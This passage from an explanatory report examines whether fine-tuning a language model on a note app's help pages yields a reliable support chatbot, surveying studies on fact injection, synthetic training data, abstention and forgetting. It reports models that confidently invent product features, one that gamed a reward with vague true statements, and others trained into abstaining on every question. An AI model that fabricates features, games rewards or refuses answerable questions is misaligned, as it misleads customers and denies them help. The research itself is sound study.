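| News: trained question | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News: reworded question | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| News: year changed to a future one | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Made-up people: trained question | 100 | 99 | 91 |
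| Made-up people: reworded question | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Renamed code: trained question | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Renamed code: writing a line of code | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Medical guidelines: trained question | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Medical guidelines: a patient's case | 54 | 36 | 30 |

The OpenAI models could repeat nearly all the new facts when given the same questions used in training. When the questions were reworded, GPT-4o failed to recall almost half of the news facts and most of the facts about made-up people. For example, it had learned that the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game at Dodger Stadium was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, but it answered 93 when the question was rephrased.

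Wu and colleagues also changed the year, asking about the same game on the same day of a future year, and counted only a refusal as correct. GPT-4o still answered 103 degrees, although it had failed to recognise the original question when only the wording changed.

The renamed code is the closest parallel to a product that has changed. After training, GPT-4o correctly stated that scikit-learn's `chi2` function was now called `chi_squared`, but when asked to write a line of code with it, the model used `chi2_stat`, which was neither the old name nor the new one. In a support chat, that would be a hallucinated feature, even though the model had stated the change correctly.

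Across all five models, accuracy averaged 37% on the reworded questions about new facts and 19% on the coding and patient questions about updated facts. The two Gemini models lowered these averages. Neither learned more than 6% of the new facts, even in the trained wording, and when asked about the made-up people, they mostly kept replying that no such person was known. The OpenAI models alone averaged about 60% and 25%.

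The training data may also have made the task harder than necessary. Every fact came with a single question, which the model saw up to 30 times, and this rewards memorising the question. Wu and colleagues tried other formats on the news dataset, such as sentences with the answer blanked out, and all of them worked less well, but they did not try several wordings of each fact. FineTuneBench is therefore good evidence about how fine-tuning performs with the simplest file a company might upload, but weaker evidence about what fine-tuning can do in general.

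OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to create new training jobs from January 6, 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini will shut down eight days later, along with all their fine-tuned versions. A company that starts fine-tuning now needs another supplier or a model whose weights it can download.

### Covering every fact

A language model can easily write several wordings of each fact, but it may write more for some facts than for others. *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied this at Microsoft with six Wikipedia articles about sporting events, five of them too recent for GPT-4 to have seen in training.

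The first method was the usual one of giving GPT-4 a section of an article and repeatedly asking for questions and answers until the result was ten times as long as the section. About 20% of the facts in the articles still had no question, and one fact had more than 25. For Jotter, the same proportion would leave about 80 product facts out of the training data, and nobody would notice unless they checked.

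In their second method, GPT-4 first breaks each section into the simplest possible statements, using full names instead of pronouns so that each makes sense alone. It then writes ten different question-answer pairs for every statement. Jotter's export page would yield at least three statements, including "Free Jotter accounts can export 20 notes at a time". The whole documentation would yield about 4,000 pairs. GPT-4 may skip statements that seem irrelevant, but the researchers checked the skipped statements by hand and put some back.

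Mecklenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on both kinds of data, using LoRA and counting only the answer tokens in the loss. With the fact-based data, accuracy rose when they went from one question per fact to five, and again when they went to ten. Models trained on the unevenly spread questions scored well on a test with the same uneven spread. On a test that covered every fact, their scores with the five-times dataset were 13 to 37% lower in relative terms. A company that generates its test and training questions the same way could miss the same gap.

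Longer training explains only some of the improvement. Training on ten wordings for three passes through the data beat training on five wordings for six passes on all six articles, though sometimes only by a few points. The fact-based datasets were about twice as long as their counterparts, which makes the two methods hard to compare exactly. Even the best fine-tuned model did not match the same base model with retrieval.

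Newer question-writing models also cover documents unevenly. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, had two Qwen3 models generate thousands of questions and other exercises about three document collections, then traced which passages each exercise drew on. Coverage rose quickly, then levelled off, leaving 6 to 25% of the text unused. Varying the requests, for example by asking for summaries or creative uses as well as factual questions, increased coverage somewhat, but different requests often led back to the same passages.

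Appearance surprisingly influenced the models, which tended to write questions about headings, tables and dense figures. When the researchers put a banner above an inconspicuous paragraph calling it the most important passage, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. In another test, they scattered leftover web-page code through the documents, and in the worst cases about nine in ten of the generated exercises were about the code. Help pages are full of headings, and a company that copies them from its website could easily copy menus and code too, so it would have to clean the pages before generating exercises.

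Depending on the documents, up to 13.3% of the smaller Qwen3 model's exercises and up to 11.8% of the larger one's also had no reliable basis in the source. This is a serious flaw for product documentation, because a model that trains on an invented setting will learn it along with the real ones. Alimaskina and colleagues found that tying each question to a fixed sentence made the selection of passages less biased. Mecklenburg and colleagues do something similar with facts.

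### An assistant trained on internal documents

The closest published test of a company assistant comes from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to training tools. Its *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes training Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. Qwen3-8B has about eight billion weights and had already been trained to chat and follow instructions. Nobody outside the company had seen the documents, so before this training the model's answers about them could only have been guesses.

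Thinking Machines measured the result with questions about the documents and with IF-eval, a common test of instruction following. The company tried continued pretraining on the documents alone, then on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% ordinary chat. It took the chat prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection, and had Qwen3-8B itself write the answers, so that the training data would include examples of the model's old behaviour. The last row of the table adds a distillation step.

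| Model | Internal questions correct | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 18% | 85% |
| After documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| After the same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's score on internal questions but nearly halved its score on following instructions. With chat data mixed in, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions but lost some of the knowledge. The company tried other proportions, including chat data alone, but none kept the instruction score at its original 85%. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still got worse at following instructions.

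Distillation means training one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. Here the student was the model that had just learned the documents, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, which still followed instructions well. The training repeats a short cycle:

1. The student writes an answer to a Tulu 3 prompt, which has nothing to do with the company.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes how probable it would have found each token.
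3. The software gives every token a penalty and adjusts the student's weights to lower it.

The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the token the student chose:

penalty = log p_student(token | text so far) − log p_teacher(token | text so far)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.03, the penalty is 3.0. If both gave it the same probability, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's own writing is the *reverse KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the student writes the text, it gets corrections on its own mistakes, which it would not get from copying model answers.

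None of the prompts concerned the internal documents, so the teacher's lack of knowledge about them did little harm. The score on internal questions even rose from 36% to 41%. Thinking Machines attributes this to better chat skills. The model had plausibly learned some facts that it failed to express in a proper answer until those skills returned.

The error rate on internal questions matters most for the second premise, and distillation barely changed it. The final model answered 59% of these questions wrongly, compared with 57% for the model trained on documents alone. Some of the 41% that the final model got right might have been lucky guesses, since the untrained model scored 18%. Few companies would let a support chatbot with this record answer customers without further help.

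The experiment only approximates Jotter's situation. The model is small, and internal company documents may be longer and messier than a set of help pages. Thinking Machines was mainly interested in recovering the chat behaviour, and it trained on raw documents, the format that did so badly for Zhao and colleagues. Better data might have raised the score considerably.

### Restating each fact many ways

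Models learn well-known facts from hundreds or thousands of different texts about them, but a company's documentation may mention a fact only once. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) addresses this problem for small collections of text with a method called EntiGraph, which generates varied texts from the original documents. First, a language model lists the important people, places and concepts in a document. Then it writes a text about how the items in every pair and every group of three relate, always with the document in its input to keep it from making things up.

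For Jotter's export page, the list might contain "PDF export", "the Share menu" and "free accounts". The model would write one text about PDF export and free accounts, another about free accounts and the Share menu, and so on. The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the list, so the texts stay varied for much longer than simple paraphrases do.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 265 articles and short books. From 1.3 million tokens of source text, GPT-4 generated 455 million, or 350 times as many. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the generated text and gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the source texts without letting it consult them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse than no training. As the amount of text grew, paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph.

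It may seem odd that a model learns more from text without any new information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model in which training only memorises the links that a text states outright. Suppose one Jotter page mentions that PDF export is in the Share menu, and another that guests cannot open the Share menu. No page states that guests can't export to PDF, so a model that memorises the two pages separately may never make the connection. EntiGraph would sooner or later write it down. In the mathematical model, the share of links that the model knows after t synthetic texts is roughly

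known(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share that the original documents state directly, and C limits how much more the synthetic texts can add. Some links are easier for a synthetic text to add than others. The chance that any one text adds a link of type k is a_k, and μ(k) is the proportion of links of that type. The easy links are added first, so progress slows and finally stops. A curve of this shape fitted the measured accuracy well. The limit depends on what follows from the source, so rewriting cannot add a fact that the documentation neither states nor implies.

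Retrieval raised the untrained model's accuracy to 60.4%, and EntiGraph achieved about 80% of that improvement without giving the model any text to consult while answering. However, each question had four options, and choosing an answer is easier than producing one. The comparison also reflects how poorly a small model uses the text it is given. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when it had the right document.

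In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared the main formats using open questions. Their own method, Active Reading, has the model come up with ways to study a document, such as drawing up a timeline, making an analogy or quizzing itself, and then carry them out. Every method that generated text produced about four billion words, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on each version.

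The tests used SimpleWikiQA, a set of questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, a set about companies' financial reports. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a separate column for the FinanceBench questions that mainly require finding a piece of information.

| Training data | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
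| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general version | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the right document in the input | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

With the same documents and the same base model, the score on SimpleWikiQA was 16% or 66%, depending only on how the researchers prepared the text. This strongly supports the view that many early failures of fine-tuning were due to the data. Active Reading even matched the base model without fine-tuning when that model could read the right document. But this result reflects the weakness of a small base model as much as the quality of the training, because a larger Llama model trained to follow instructions reached 90.6% with the document.

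FinanceBench is the better guide for a company because its questions come from business documents. Even after the best training, the model got about a third of the information-finding questions wrong, roughly twice as many as when it had the document in its input.

Coverage does not explain Active Reading's better results. When Lin and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions, the generated question-answer pairs contained the answers at least as often as the Active Reading texts did. But the pairs were much more alike, and their benefit levelled off as the researchers generated more. Covering every fact, as Mecklenburg and colleagues recommend, therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, because the facts also have to appear in varied texts.

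The method does not need a stronger model to write the texts. Llama 3.1 8B learned slightly more from texts it wrote itself than from those of a model almost nine times its size. The method may not need elaborate study plans either. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating a large amount of text from a small set of carefully designed prompts beat several strong competing methods.

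Generating enough text is feasible for a small product. At EntiGraph's ratio of 350 to one, Jotter's 10,000 words would become 3.5 million, which a current model can write cheaply. But no one at Jotter could read all 3.5 million words to check that they never describe a feature the app lacks.

### Facts that remain hard to learn

Even with good data, some product facts are harder to teach than others. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models consistently had more trouble with numbers than with facts about categories. The wrong numbers were hard to spot because they were nearly always about the right size. One model was taught that a campaign had 578 donors and later gave the number as 912. Prices, storage limits and deadlines are among the facts customers ask about most, and a model that gives Jotter's export limit as 30 notes instead of 20 would sound believable.

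A model can also mix up similar facts. Lin and colleagues asked one of their weaker models who had received a certain engineering award in 2010, and it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the award in a different year. The model had clearly learned something from the right document. A model has many chances to make the same mistake about a product with free, team and business plans.

Fine-tuning becomes less accurate as the collection of facts grows. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as they went from 20 facts to 4,000, even though they increased the training data in proportion. Lin and colleagues saw a substantial drop on SimpleWikiQA when they added 16 times as many other Wikipedia documents to the training. They could reverse it by training more aggressively and mixing in a lot of general text, but this made training much longer. When they applied Active Reading to all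 of Wikipedia, the model correctly answered only 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, the larger test from which SimpleWikiQA comes. That was still three times its starting score and better than some far larger models. Jotter is a favourable case because it has only 400 facts, and a software company with tens of thousands of help pages would have a much harder task.

The most persistent problem is getting models to reason from the facts they learn. Wu and colleagues trained models on the exact weight of a made-up person, then asked whether that person weighed more than 150 pounds. The largest improvement was from 38 to 45%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On questions that compared two people, no model got more than 39% right. Zhao and colleagues got somewhat better results by adding worked examples of reasoning to the training data, but scores on reasoning questions stayed low,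 and the models did worse on direct questions.

Customers often ask such questions. Someone on Jotter's free plan may ask whether they can export 50 notes at once, without asking what the limit is. Synthetic documents can help by including the answers to some of these questions, as the text about exporting three times does. But the company can't foresee them all, and a model that recites the 20-note limit perfectly may still tell this customer that the export will work.

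## Answers about features the documentation does not mention

According to the third premise, a chatbot that has learned all of Jotter's product facts will say no or decline to answer when a customer asks about something those facts don't cover, such as the Excel export. But ordinary documentation contains few examples of either response.

### When silence means "no"

In logic, the *closed-world assumption* treats whatever a source doesn't state as false. It suits a railway timetable, which lists every train, so a traveller who finds no 3 a.m. departure can conclude that there isn't one. The *open-world assumption* treats whatever the source doesn't state as unknown. It suits a guidebook that lists only some restaurants, since the town may have a sushi bar that the guidebook leaves out.

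The same facts can therefore support different answers, depending on whether they are assumed to be complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives models the same facts and question but varies this assumption. One version treats the facts as complete only for certain subjects, which is probably closest to real documentation. Jotter's pricing page, for example, is likely to list every plan, while its export page may describe only the most popular format.

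Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state that silence justifies a "no" only when the source is complete and covers everything the question asks about. A complete list of the export formats in Jotter's phone app would not settle what the desktop app can do. The researchers wrote 2,500 pairs of test items, keeping the question and facts the same within each pair and changing only the source's coverage. With a plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly said "no" in 40.8% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown", Qwen3.5-9B in 37.2% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%.

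The models did worst when they had to infer from a source's type that it was incomplete. In the four main prompting conditions, no model got more than 27.9% of these cases right. Telling a model to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. For Qwen3.5-9B, this instruction cut wrong "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised needless "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6%.

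These models were at least given the source text, whereas a fine-tuned chatbot that answers from its weights has no text to check for completeness.

### Why weights have no marked edge

A database search for "Excel export" returns nothing if there is no entry, but a language model has no equivalent of an empty result. After "Can I export my notes to Excel?", it gives both "Yes" and "No" some probability. These probabilities depend on everything the model has learned about note-taking apps, spreadsheets and how support staff write, as well as on Jotter's page about PDFs. The weights don't record that the documentation ended after 400 facts, or that Excel was not among them.

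*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on nonexistent concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. One would expect this if the model treats the two in much the same way. Jotter has few help pages, so it is a rare subject at best.

### A hundred plausible features

Suppose customers ask about 100 plausible features of Jotter. Of these, 30 exist, including PDF export, and 70 don't, including Excel export, handwriting recognition and a shared calendar. The company turns its documentation into question-answer pairs about the 30 real features, and every answer is "yes".

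A careful model would say "yes" to the 30 real features and "no" to the other 70. An agreeable model would say "yes" to all 100. The training penalty covers only the pairs in the training data:

loss = −Σ log p("yes" | question about feature i), for i from 1 to 30

Both models give "yes" a probability of 1 for every one of these questions. Since −log 1 is 0, both have a total loss of zero, so training does not favor the careful one. The agreeable model invents 70 features but would still score 100% on any test the company made from the same documentation. Extra wordings, which helped models so much in learning the facts, make no difference here because the answer to every wording is still "yes".

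Real documentation also supports some "no" answers. For instance, a customer on the free plan who wants to export 50 notes should be told no, because the limit is 20 per export. But a limit like this concerns a feature that exists, and the model could learn it without learning anything about Excel.

A theorem about a related problem suggests that this obstacle is basic. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that must decide whether a language model ever produces false statements. They prove that, for most collections of possible worlds, a detector given an endless supply of true statements can't be sure of eventually reaching the right verdict, even with unlimited computing power. If it also sees false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection.

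The theorem applies to detectors, not fine-tuned chatbots, and it allows exceptions. If someone guarantees that a finite list contains every feature, for example, a detector can reject anything not on it. That guarantee is again the closed-world assumption, and few companies could honestly make it about their help pages.

### Adding "no" and "not documented"

The obvious fix is to add negative examples. Suppose the company writes "no" pairs for 20 of the 70 missing features. If the agreeable model gives the correct "no" a probability of one in a hundred, each pair adds 4.6 to the loss, or 92 in total, so training pushes the model away from always saying "yes".

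That leaves 50 missing features without a training pair. The model's answers about them depend on what it learns from the 20 that have one. If most of those 20 involve handwriting and speech recognition, the model may learn to deny that such features exist but still say that every file format is supported.

Pairs that answer "not documented" are easier to produce than pairs that answer "no", which require somebody at Jotter to confirm that the app lacks the feature. An answer such as "The documentation doesn't mention an Excel export, so I can't confirm that there is one" requires only a search of the documentation, and a language model could write thousands of such answers about made-up features. The answer is also correct even if the feature exists. It is less useful to the customer, though, so the company would still want a plain "no" for the missing features that people ask about most.

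No list of missing features can be complete, because there is no end to the things an app doesn't do. Combining 30 file formats, four kinds of device and three price plans gives 360 possible questions about export alone, and users can also ask whether an export includes images or can run overnight.

Many of the false answers would concern details of existing features rather than separate features. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on writing software documentation, found technical inaccuracies, such as a wrong default or scope, in 36.6% of submissions, and fabricated content, such as invented settings, in only 6.1%. One agent wrote that a default in Helm, a tool for installing software, applied to both new installations and upgrades, when existing installations kept the old behaviour unless the user switched them. A Jotter chatbot could similarly say, wrongly, that PDF export works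 offline. Hardly anyone listing missing features would think to include offline export.

The negative examples are therefore useful mainly if the model learns a general habit from them.

### How models answer unfamiliar questions

In an early study, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed that models can learn such a habit, and that it depends on the unfamiliar examples in the training data. They fine-tuned the small model Llama 2 7B on two sets of quiz questions. For one set, they measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones.

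They start from the observation that fine-tuning can't easily teach a model the answers to questions about things it has never met. The model can still lower its penalty on these questions by making what they call an intelligent "blind guess". This is the single distribution of answers that fits all the unfamiliar training examples best:

P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, s_i), over all unfamiliar examples i

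Here s_i is the training answer for example i and L is the penalty. The formula doesn't include the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would default to the same guess for any new question about something unfamiliar.

In one experiment, models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, with only the unfamiliar training examples differing between them. The answers to these examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for one model and split equally between B and C for another. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers in its unfamiliar training examples.

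The researchers compared three sets of training answers to open-ended quiz questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random, the model's abstentions no longer depended on how familiar a question was.

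Jotter was not in the base model's training data, so every fact about it is unfamiliar to the model, and all the fine-tuning answers are "yes". If Kang and colleagues are right, the model will probably answer "yes" to a question about any other feature. Their explanation would also fit GPT-4o's answers to the date-changed questions in FineTuneBench, where it gave the temperature at a past baseball game as the answer for a future one.

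Their hypothesis also gives a rough estimate of how much negative examples help. With 30 "yes" pairs and 20 "no" pairs, the model would guess "yes" 60% of the time, so it would invent about 30 of the 50 missing features that have no pair. If the company replaced the 20 "no" pairs with 270 "not documented" pairs about made-up features, only 10% of the training answers would be "yes", and the model would invent about seven of the 70 missing features. This assumes that the model can't tell the untrained features apart at all. Under the same assumption, it would usually say "not documented" about any real feature it had failed to learn.

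The standard method of abstention training doesn't suit new facts either. As *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes it, developers find out which questions a model already answers correctly and train it to decline the rest. Using this method on a fresh base model would teach the chatbot to decline every question about Jotter. The company would first have to teach the model the facts, then test which ones it had learned, and then decide where it should abstain.

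Fine-tuning can even remove a model's existing caution. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that declined to answer questions about things they didn't know, but gave confident, fabricated answers to the same questions after fine-tuning on other new facts. So a base model that answers "I don't know" when asked about Jotter could become less reliable about the Excel export after fine-tuning on facts about PDFs.

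### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Base models also tend to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so tuning a model to score well on such tests also trains it to guess.

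This kind of grading can hide invented features. With the 100 features, a model that says "yes" to the 30 real ones and "not documented" to the other 70 scores 30 points. The agreeable model that says "yes" to all 100 also scores 30, although it has invented 70 features.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it on average

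p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. On the 100 features, the careful model keeps its 30 points and the agreeable one falls to 30 − 210, or −180.

They also argue that errors begin earlier, when a base model first learns from a large body of text. To produce only true statements, a model must be able to tell them from plausible false ones. They prove that if plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, the model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in an even mix of true and false ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 30% of such facts appear only once in the training text, the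 model should get at least 30% of them wrong. Many product facts also follow no pattern. For example, nothing about note-taking implies a limit of 20 notes per export. These results apply to a model's original training and don't predict its error rate after fine-tuning.

A company can adopt the scoring rule for its own tests without waiting for others to change theirs, and so notice the agreeable model before customers do. But how well a threshold works depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. If the model is 95% sure that Jotter exports to Excel, it will say so even with t at 0.9, whether or not Jotter does. Kalai and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are correct, which training could use. They also note that searching for documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading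 still rewards guessing when the search fails.

### Training a model to abstain

Supporters of fine-tuning have a reasonable reply to all this, which is to train the model to abstain as well as to answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, did this with reinforcement learning, using an automatic check in place of human ratings. They call their method *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. It works as follows:

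1. The researchers select real user requests that call for factual answers and collect up to ten relevant web pages for each.
2. The model writes several answers to a request.
3. For each answer, a search picks out the most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether anything in the answer contradicts the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.
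5. Training raises the probability of the rewarded answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the full reward, as does a correct answer. Because of the penalty in the last step, the easiest way for the model to get rewards is to keep its correct answers and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know".

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on two tests of factual knowledge, PopQA and GPQA. The instructions told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain.

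| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Correct answers, share of questions attempted | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It lost few correct answers. On PopQA, the figures imply that they fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess every time, it did as well as before, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

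This is strong evidence that a model can learn to hold back its likely errors. But the checking model checks only for contradictions. If Jotter used its own documentation as the evidence, the invented answer "Yes, you can export to Excel" would earn the same reward as an honest "not documented", because no page mentions Excel and so neither answer contradicts the documentation.

Jotter could instead reward only claims that the documentation supports. Chen and colleagues tried a reward based on the percentage of supported claims, and the model learned to raise its score with vague or irrelevant true statements. It also gave wrong answers to 42.3% of questions on average across the two tests, compared with 27.6% with the binary reward. They did not test a reward that required every claim in an answer to have support, so it is still unclear whether one would work for product documentation.

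### Whether the habit carries over to new subjects

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether abstention carries over reliably. If it did, a company could choose a base model that already abstains well and expect it to abstain on questions about Jotter.

In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), Zhou, Jin and colleagues trained small models on questions, some unanswerable, about who held a position or was married to whom at a given time. They then tested the models on other subjects. One test included 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a collection of reading exercises. After supervised fine-tuning on the time questions, Qwen2.5-7B correctly abstained on 1,062 of them, up from 193, but its needless abstentions also rose from 19 to 330. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct abstentions on the SQuAD questions fell from 1,266 to 11, though before training it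 had also abstained needlessly 1,047 times.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model also got better at declining on two tests not used in training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Changing this behavior may therefore be easy, but a company also has to get the model to abstain on the right questions.

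In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models only on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is greater than c. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule on a different scale. Each problem came with an instruction about how careful to be, and the researchers set c to match. They then tested a model on unanswerable questions from fields such as history, geography and medicine. Its abstention score, which accounts for both missed and needless abstentions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.472 with an instruction to take some risks and 0.677 with the most cautious instruction. A standard chat model of the same size scored 0.590.

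Even when a learned habit of abstaining carries over to new questions, training may not be the best way to instill it. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model learned to abstain on one set of questions and carried this over to another. Depending on the training questions, it chose correctly between the possible answers and abstaining 68.2% or 72.6% of the time. Without this training, the same model reached 70.2% when its prompt offered abstention as an option.

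All of these models are small by current standards, and none of the studies trained a model on a product's documentation and then asked it about features the product lacks. That case may be harder than moving from mathematics to history, because an invented Jotter feature closely resembles the real ones and the model has just learned to talk confidently about Jotter.

### How many answerable questions it costs

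A model that always abstains never invents anything, so evaluating a method requires counting both the inventions it prevents and the good answers it loses. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measures both for models that can draw on retrieved passages as well as their own knowledge. Two of the models had been trained to abstain with a method called Trust-Align.

| Model | Correctly abstained, before and after training | Answerable questions attempted after training |
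|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 42.7% |

Every other model setup in the comparison attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions. The Trust-Align models were about as accurate as before on the questions they did attempt. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this kind of training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving that trade-off. A Jotter chatbot with the Trust-Align models' attempt rate would answer questions about only 13 of the 30 real features. Chen and colleagues' model lost a much smaller share of its correct answers, so the size of this loss evidently depends on the method.

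Training a model to abstain can also easily make it abstain too often. In Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable. When they raised the share to 50%, it abstained on every question.

Arora and colleagues explain how a model can get stuck like this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns from differences between the rewards for its own attempts. Once it abstains nearly every time, almost all its attempts earn the same reward, and the pressure to change fades. In one of their runs, a model trained this way ended up abstaining on every training problem. They avoid this by maximising

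(1 − c) × log p(correct) + c × log(1 − p(wrong))

The first logarithm falls steeply as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so training still pushes a model that has stopped answering to start again. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, which is sensible because it would have got most of them wrong.

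A support chatbot gets a different mix of questions, most of them probably about things the documentation covers. If it often answers "I can't confirm that" about PDF export, customers will take questions to human staff that it could have handled. Mistakes also vary in seriousness, since an invented refund policy can end up before a tribunal and an invented keyboard shortcut wastes a few seconds. The prompt sets how cautious Arora and colleagues' model is, so a company using such a model could ask for more caution about prices and refunds than about shortcuts.

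## How learning new facts damages old ones

Training stores Jotter's facts by changing numbers that also shape the model's answers about everything else. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the case for fine-tuning, that the model loses nothing important. For example, a customer switching to Jotter from Evernote might ask what an ENEX file is. A model that could explain before fine-tuning that this is the format in which Evernote exports notes may get it wrong afterwards.

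### Known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Later studies build on this experiment.

The researchers first had to find out which questions the model could already answer. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most likely answer and 16 more drawn at random. They then sorted the questions by the results.

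| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only a randomly drawn answer is ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model did not already know. They tested the model on other questions, which it could answer only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

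The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, probably because the known examples all train the same skill, retrieving an answer the model already has. Learning one known example therefore helps with the rest, while each unknown fact has to be learned separately. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

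After the peak, accuracy fell as the model learned more of the unknown facts. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives about 40.6% if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns everything. The damage was much greater when all the training facts were unknown, with accuracy on highly known test questions falling from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The damage also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

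The researchers suggest stopping the training early or removing the unknown facts. Neither helps Jotter, because its product facts are the unknown ones. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", which prevented the later decline in accuracy but would not teach the chatbot anything about Jotter. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) refines the removal of unknown facts by adjusting each claim in a training answer to what the base model knows, and recommends retrieval or continued pretraining for new facts.

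### A different error from inventing a feature

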